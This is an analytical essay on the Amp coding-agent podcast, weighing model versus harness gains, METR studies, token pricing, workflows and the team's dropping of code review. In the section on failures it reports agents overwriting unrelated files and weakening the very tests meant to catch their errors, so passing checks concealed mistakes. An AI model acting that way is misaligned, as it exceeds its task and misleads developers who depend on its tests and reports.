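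In the first episode of the second season, Ball credited later models, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable, with enabling agents to test their own changes. He insisted that Amp had no secret instructions telling them how. But the team had given the agents a long setup script and dozens of instruction files, and had rebuilt the harness that spring, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models.

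Two earlier episodes better separate the model's effect from the harness's. Claude 3.7 hardly used the subagent Amp gave it for general tasks, but Sonnet 4 used it more, which suggests the change came from the model. GPT-5 went from awful to usable in a couple of weeks while Cheek changed the prompts, which suggests that improvement came from the harness. Neither comparison shows how large the effect was.

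### Was the pace as fast as they said?

In the first episode, Ball guessed that builders had tapped perhaps 5% of what Claude 3.7 could do. He said that even if models stopped improving that day, builders would still have years of work finding better ways to use them. The models kept improving, and by January 2026 Ball thought it was a waste of time to build an agent around a model as old as Claude 3.7, because newer models no longer had its problems.

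His advice to judge "the trajectory" and ignore the snapshot has held up better. In March 2025 a reader emailed to say that Ball's website still named Zed as his employer. Ball gave the email to the agent, which found the right page and corrected it. The reader pointed out that Ball could have done it himself in five seconds. In August 2026 Ball handled another request from the public in much the same way, with a prompt that read like a text message. This time Fable added a new setting across several of Amp's services, and Ball had it watch the release to make sure the change went live.

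He also expected speed to change everything. In Amp's *Episode 4* (2025), he described winning over sceptics with a demonstration by Cerebras, a chip maker whose hardware ran small models at thousands of tokens per second. At that speed, a model that is right only 70% of the time can still beat a human typist because the user can try again, but only if answers are also quick to check. By Amp's episode of August 2026, OpenAI was introducing a mode that ran at about 750 tokens per second, and Ball said he had no access to it. So far, the changes he describes have come mostly from agents that work longer without help.

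METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures something close to that. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks, most of them in software, and gave the same tasks to models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was around 50 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, which came out nine months after Claude 3.7, was 4 hours 49 minutes. That is nearly six times as long as Claude 3.7's horizon, while the earlier trend would have made it about two and a half times as long.

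That supports the hosts' sense of speed, but the estimate is uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over twenty, and the lower end is roughly where the old trend would have put the model. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the horizon was only 27 minutes, which is short for a factory where agents work unsupervised. The tasks also have clearer goals than most paid work and are scored automatically.

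The estimates don't show whether November 2025 was a turning point either. In January 2026 Ball called Gemini 3 an inflection point, but by August he thought progress had followed a smooth curve, and Slack teased him about the change. Ball plausibly attributed the apparent jump to people's opinions of agents lagging months behind the models. He had noticed that many sceptics changed their minds over Christmas, when they finally tried a new model.

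The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to the factory. It gives agents real freelance projects, in fields such as design, architecture and video, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. By November 2026 the best score had risen to 41.3%, according to Anthropic. The index tests the model and harness together, so the gain may come partly from better harnesses. Even the best agent fell short on more than half of the projects, so somebody has to check the results.

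## What did the agent cost, and how did it change the way they work?

Ball and Slack have always weighed the price of tokens against the price of the time a programmer spends checking the agent's work. In the podcast's first episode, Slack called the agent expensive. He and Ball had spent about $1,000 on it in less than a month, but he said he would happily pay that much for every programmer at Sourcegraph.

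### Why they distrusted flat subscriptions

Many coding tools at the time cost a flat $10 or $20 a month. In the podcast's second episode, Ball argued that flat pricing makes an agent worse. The seller earns a fixed amount from each user but pays the model's maker for every token, so it saves money by making fewer requests. When an edit fails, it is cheapest to show the user the error and stop, but Amp let the model try again. Ball thought much of the prototype's "magic" came from not limiting these retries.

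Undoing a change was another of his examples. A seller who wants to save tokens builds restore points, which cost nothing to use. Amp's users could tell the model to undo its work, which it did fairly well but with more tokens.

Charging by use creates the opposite incentive, because a seller who bills for every token has little reason to stop an agent that is getting nowhere. The prototype also hid its prices unless the programmer turned on a setting whose name insulted people who cared about cost. Slack, who compared a visible price to a taxi meter, thought large companies didn't need to see the price.

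Ball predicted that usage-based pricing, or some other scheme, would replace flat rates, and he was about half right. In January 2026 Amp still had no subscription, and in the podcast's ninth episode Slack explained that people wanted to pay $200 a month for $2,000 worth of tokens. Anthropic could offer that because it owned its models and had already paid for enough computers to handle peak demand, but Amp had to buy its tokens. A subscription would also make it harder to switch models, because a better but more expensive one would look to subscribers like a tenfold price rise.

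Amp offered users credits funded by advertising. Ball announced in *Joy and Curiosity 69* that they could get up to $10 a day and spend it on Opus 4.5. Slack hoped the credits would make people more willing to experiment and to adapt their code for agents.

By that summer Amp was selling subscriptions after all, and users could also connect their ChatGPT subscriptions to it. In Amp's August episode, Slack said there was no evidence that subscriptions lose money. He compared them to economy seats, which an airline has good reason to sell once it has bought the plane.

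404 Media's *The AI Tokenpocalypse Is Here* describes companies rushing to cut their spending after AI providers began charging by the token. Some used a tool that makes models talk like cavemen. Flat rates still exist, though. Software Mansion's *Some words about models* describes two pricing systems, one charging by the token and the other charging a monthly fee with a usage limit. The limit protects the seller from heavy users without making the agent give up after each failed edit. Ball's argument left out this possibility.

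### When a cheap model costs more

In September 2026, Ball and Slack discussed a company that allowed each engineer €50 of tokens a week, according to Amp's episode notes. If an engineer costs €100 an hour, that equals half an hour's work. The hosts argued that cheap models end up costing more. Slack had similarly said in January that a smart model is often faster and cheaper if you measure what it takes to finish the job.

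A made-up example shows when this is true. Suppose a strong model costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a weak one costs $1 and succeeds 30% of the time. Repeating the task until it works costs an average of $6.25 with the strong model and $3.33 with the weak one, so the weak model is cheaper on tokens alone. Now suppose a programmer paid $100 an hour spends six minutes checking each attempt. A finished task then costs an average of $18.75 with the strong model and nearly $37 with the weak one.

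In this example, the strong model is better value only because of the human checking. If automatic tests catch the failures, as Ball and Slack increasingly expect, the weak model may be better value again, unless it uses many more tokens per attempt.

They also accepted that the best models would be too expensive for some people. Slack advised programmers who have to be stingy with tokens to find a job where they don't, because he saw a tight budget as a sign that the work isn't creating enough value. He sells an agent, so he has a commercial interest in that advice. Ball expected the shortage to pass within one to three years, after which people would use tokens like electricity, without counting the watts. Households still pay for the electricity they use, so the comparison also fits his earlier forecast of usage-based pricing.

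### Nine minutes

Ball had felt the sticker shock of paying by the token. Over Christmas 2024 he made a silly emoji game with Aider and saw that he had spent $15. He thought every engineer who sees such a number then compares it with their hourly rate. He estimated that the login repair cost $10 to $15. At $100 an hour, a rate chosen for illustration, a $15 session has to save nine minutes to break even. The $1,000 that he and Slack spent that month comes to $500 each, so at the same rate the agent had to save each of them five hours.

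Later bills were much larger. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the founder of a company with about 700 people isn't worried about spending $2,000 a month per employee, because an engineer costs $200,000 to $400,000 a year. That would add 6 to 12% to the cost of an engineer. The founder is also comfortable with $5,000 a month, which would add 15 to 30%. Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* describes a team that did worry when its agents cost $10,000 a week, enough to hire a "pretty good engineer". Within a couple of days, the team had cut its spending sharply while keeping most of its speed.

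The comparison with salaries only works if the agent saves time. METR tested whether AI does so in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the same models that Amp's prototype used. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. At that rate, an hour's task takes about 71 minutes, and at $100 an hour the extra time costs $19, not counting tokens.

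Unlike METR's programmers, who knew their projects very well, Ball was working in TypeScript and Svelte, where he was no expert and would have had to look many things up. He accepted that he might be faster by hand when he already knew which line to change.

The gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured is a bigger problem for the podcast, because nearly all the time savings the hosts report are their own estimates. In the fourth episode, Ball described spending two hours on failed attempts and wondering whether the agent had made him any faster. He decided that without it he would have found the task harder than expected, put it off and lost motivation. He may have been right, but METR's programmers also believed that AI had saved them time.

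METR started a second study in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reported that AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for programmers returning from the first trial, with a range from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4%, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these results unreliable. Many participants had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the study probably missed some of the work where AI helps most. Some also ran several agents at once, as Ball and Slack do, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but couldn't say by how much.

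### Drawing the lines

In the podcast's third episode, Slack estimated that AI had gone from writing about 40% of his code to about 85% within a few weeks. He had loved programming since he was about eight, and he compared the change to a soccer player seeing the sport vanish from the planet. Ball guessed that AI had written about 80% of Amp. These estimates cover only the code, though, and not the rest of the work. Slack called AI his "first drafter", and Ball said that people still had to design the architecture.

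Ball compared his new job to painting by numbers, where he draws the lines and the agent fills in the colours. When he wanted a small component for a web page, he knew it belonged in one file, so he only checked that the agent stayed in that file and didn't much care about the code inside. For a feature that ran through the whole program, he first read enough of the code to decide where the boundaries should be.

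Keeping tasks small was part of the same habit. Slack would run two agents at once, telling one to work only in the web page's folder and the other only in the server's. Some users had the agent write a list of steps, do only the first and leave the next to a fresh agent. Liu said in the fifth episode that he used to ask for too much at once, and that the agent would go seriously wrong after a few bad changes. He learned from watching a colleague to ask for a plan first.

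Amp also let people learn from each other without sitting together. In March 2025, Quinn Slack added a server that stored conversations, so users could send colleagues a link to a thread. The colleagues could see how large a task the user had given the agent, what limits the user had set and where the agent had gone wrong. Slack noticed that sceptics on the team were more willing to try the agent after seeing respected colleagues succeed with it.

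The threads also became a record of the code. Programmers began linking to the thread in the commit message, the short note saved with each change, so that readers could see what the author had asked for. Slack imagined changing a security requirement and then finding all the code that agents had written to meet the old one. That would help answer the complaint that nobody understands code written by AI, but only if somebody reads the threads. Ball admitted that they are less orderly than a carefully written commit message.

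After starting the agent, Ball would switch to another window while he waited and come back when it played a sound. He said everyone who started working this way had trouble staying focused, and he had heard of one programmer who developed a phone habit. The team responded by starting more agents and no longer watching them.

### Changing the code and dropping the editor

Slack agreed with Ball that programmers would adapt their code to suit agents, and he gave an economic reason. Few companies besides Google and Meta had built excellent systems for compiling and testing code, because the work was enormous and only human programmers benefited. The work is easier to justify if it also helps agents that can produce far more code.

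The first changes were simple. Models struggled to edit very large files, so users split them up. When customers asked for Amp to handle their 9,000-line files, Slack refused because he thought they should split the files instead. He also began using classes, a common way of organising code, in TypeScript because models use them, even though he dislikes them. Ball was willing to use a slightly worse library if agents were better at using it.

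Sometimes a change that helped agents made work harder for people. In Amp's *Episode 10* (2026), Ball said a colleague had rewritten the program that checks the team's Svelte code. The new version suited the agents but made VS Code, the editor half the team used, worse to work in. The team briefly went back to the old version, but both hosts were willing to make human work less comfortable if the agents gained enough.

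In the same episode, they announced that Amp's editor extension would stop working in about 60 days. The extension showed the agent in a sidebar next to the code, which made sense when the programmer followed every step. By the time of the episode, some tasks took 45 minutes, and the hosts saw no point in watching. Slack also said that a small team couldn't maintain the extension and keep up with new models. He said he wanted to "burn the boats", and refused to leave the extension available without maintenance.

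This was a big change from May 2025, when he wanted to make Amp "really first class" in VS Code. Slack's idea of the customer had also changed. In the first episode, he wanted a product that every programmer in a company could use, not just the 5% who are most online. He now wanted Amp to serve the 1% who are furthest ahead, who he thought did only the last 20% of their work in an editor.

### Failures that look like success

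The hosts admitted that the agent had made some alarming mistakes. In April 2025, Slack asked it to let people view shared threads without logging in, and it overwrote one of the website's pages and a server file. He thought even a dumb model should have avoided that. That day the agent had also botched two of about 14 files in another set of changes. During Ball's two hours of failed attempts, he once named the wrong component in his prompt, and another time an unrelated file he had open misled the agent.

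A programmer will soon notice an overwritten page. The test that replaced what it was supposed to test and the test suite that ran faster by using stand-ins are more dangerous, because the agent damaged the checks that should have revealed the mistakes. A programmer who saw only that the test passed or that the suite ran faster would have been reassured.

Slack suggested that bad code from an agent is less worrying than bad code from a colleague, because a colleague's probably reflects a misunderstanding that they will repeat elsewhere, while an agent's mistakes are closer to random. He had been alarmed at first to find messy code behind a feature he liked, a sound that plays when the agent needs the user. But models also repeat some mistakes, such as Claude 3.7's needless comments, and because thousands of programmers use the same model, these can spread further than any one colleague's.

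### From reading the code to trusting the team

The notes to the third episode call reviews "still very much needed". By late 2025, Latent Space was introducing the Amp team as people who released changes 15 times a day without code reviews. In January 2026, Slack said that Amp's core programmers had pushed changes straight to the main version of the code "since day one".

These statements are compatible if they refer to different kinds of review. In March 2025, Slack was talking about reading the agent's draft himself, especially when it touched logins. Formal code review requires a second person to approve the change. Slack argued for dropping this step because code written by an agent and read by a trusted senior engineer has already had two pairs of eyes on it, so it should be at least as good as code that one person writes and another reviews.

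That argument depends on the engineer reading the code. By October 2026 Ball no longer looked at unit tests, the small tests that check one piece of a program, and the team was using agents to review changes but still had no mandatory review. So the second reader was now often another agent, which weakens Slack's original comparison.

The hosts had other reasons for dropping approval in code review. Quinn Slack said that people had never reviewed code well and would do worse with ten times as much of it. A slow review also cancels the benefit of a fast agent. At Amp, programmers can hide unfinished features behind a switch, and agents monitor releases. Everyone on the team uses the product all day and relies on a shared culture to keep out poor work. Some listeners replied that they had also stopped asking for approval, while others said their security teams would never allow it.

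Research on security supports the second group. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 200 programming tasks from open-source projects. Human programmers had introduced security flaws when they did the same tasks. One agent using Claude Sonnet 4 produced working solutions 61% of the time, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. The results show that a screenshot or a passing test of a feature can't establish that it is safe. The rates don't describe Amp's code today, because the tasks were chosen to be risky and models have improved since.

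*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't. The adopters wrote much more code at first, but that gain faded within a couple of months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and the code's complexity by about 40%, and both increases lasted. Cursor then required more manual work than Amp does now, but the study followed projects for months, which a demonstration can't do.

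Review doesn't have to slow a team down as much as Slack fears. Honeycomb's *Embracing the Code Review Bottleneck* describes a team that kept reviewing AI-generated changes even when there were a great many of them. The team says that it kept up its speed and that its members learned more about each other's work, though this is one team's account of itself, like Amp's. Amp's programmers can repair a mistake quickly because they know the product and release changes all day, but a quick repair can't undo a data leak.

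### The people companies don't hire

In May 2025, Slack said that many companies had held their number of engineers steady for economic reasons, and that some now wondered whether they would need more. He argued that unfilled positions matter more for total employment than layoffs do. For example, a company with 100 engineers that grew by 15% a year would have 152 after three years, so a hiring freeze would mean 52 fewer jobs, while a 20% layoff would remove only 20. The result depends on how fast the company would have grown without the freeze.

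Slack expected a larger change if an agent cost 20% of an engineer's salary, which he thought was at the high end. He thought companies would then have to change how they organise their teams. Ball preferred to describe the agent as a tool that lets him take longer strides, and said he didn't think about whether it would replace programmers.

Amp grew from 19 people in February 2026 to 21 in October. It has no departments, and the hosts say they don't hire more people to avoid setting priorities. Everyone there writes code and chose to work this way. Quinn Slack mentioned a customer with at least 20,000 engineers that was still asking whether all of them should get an agent.
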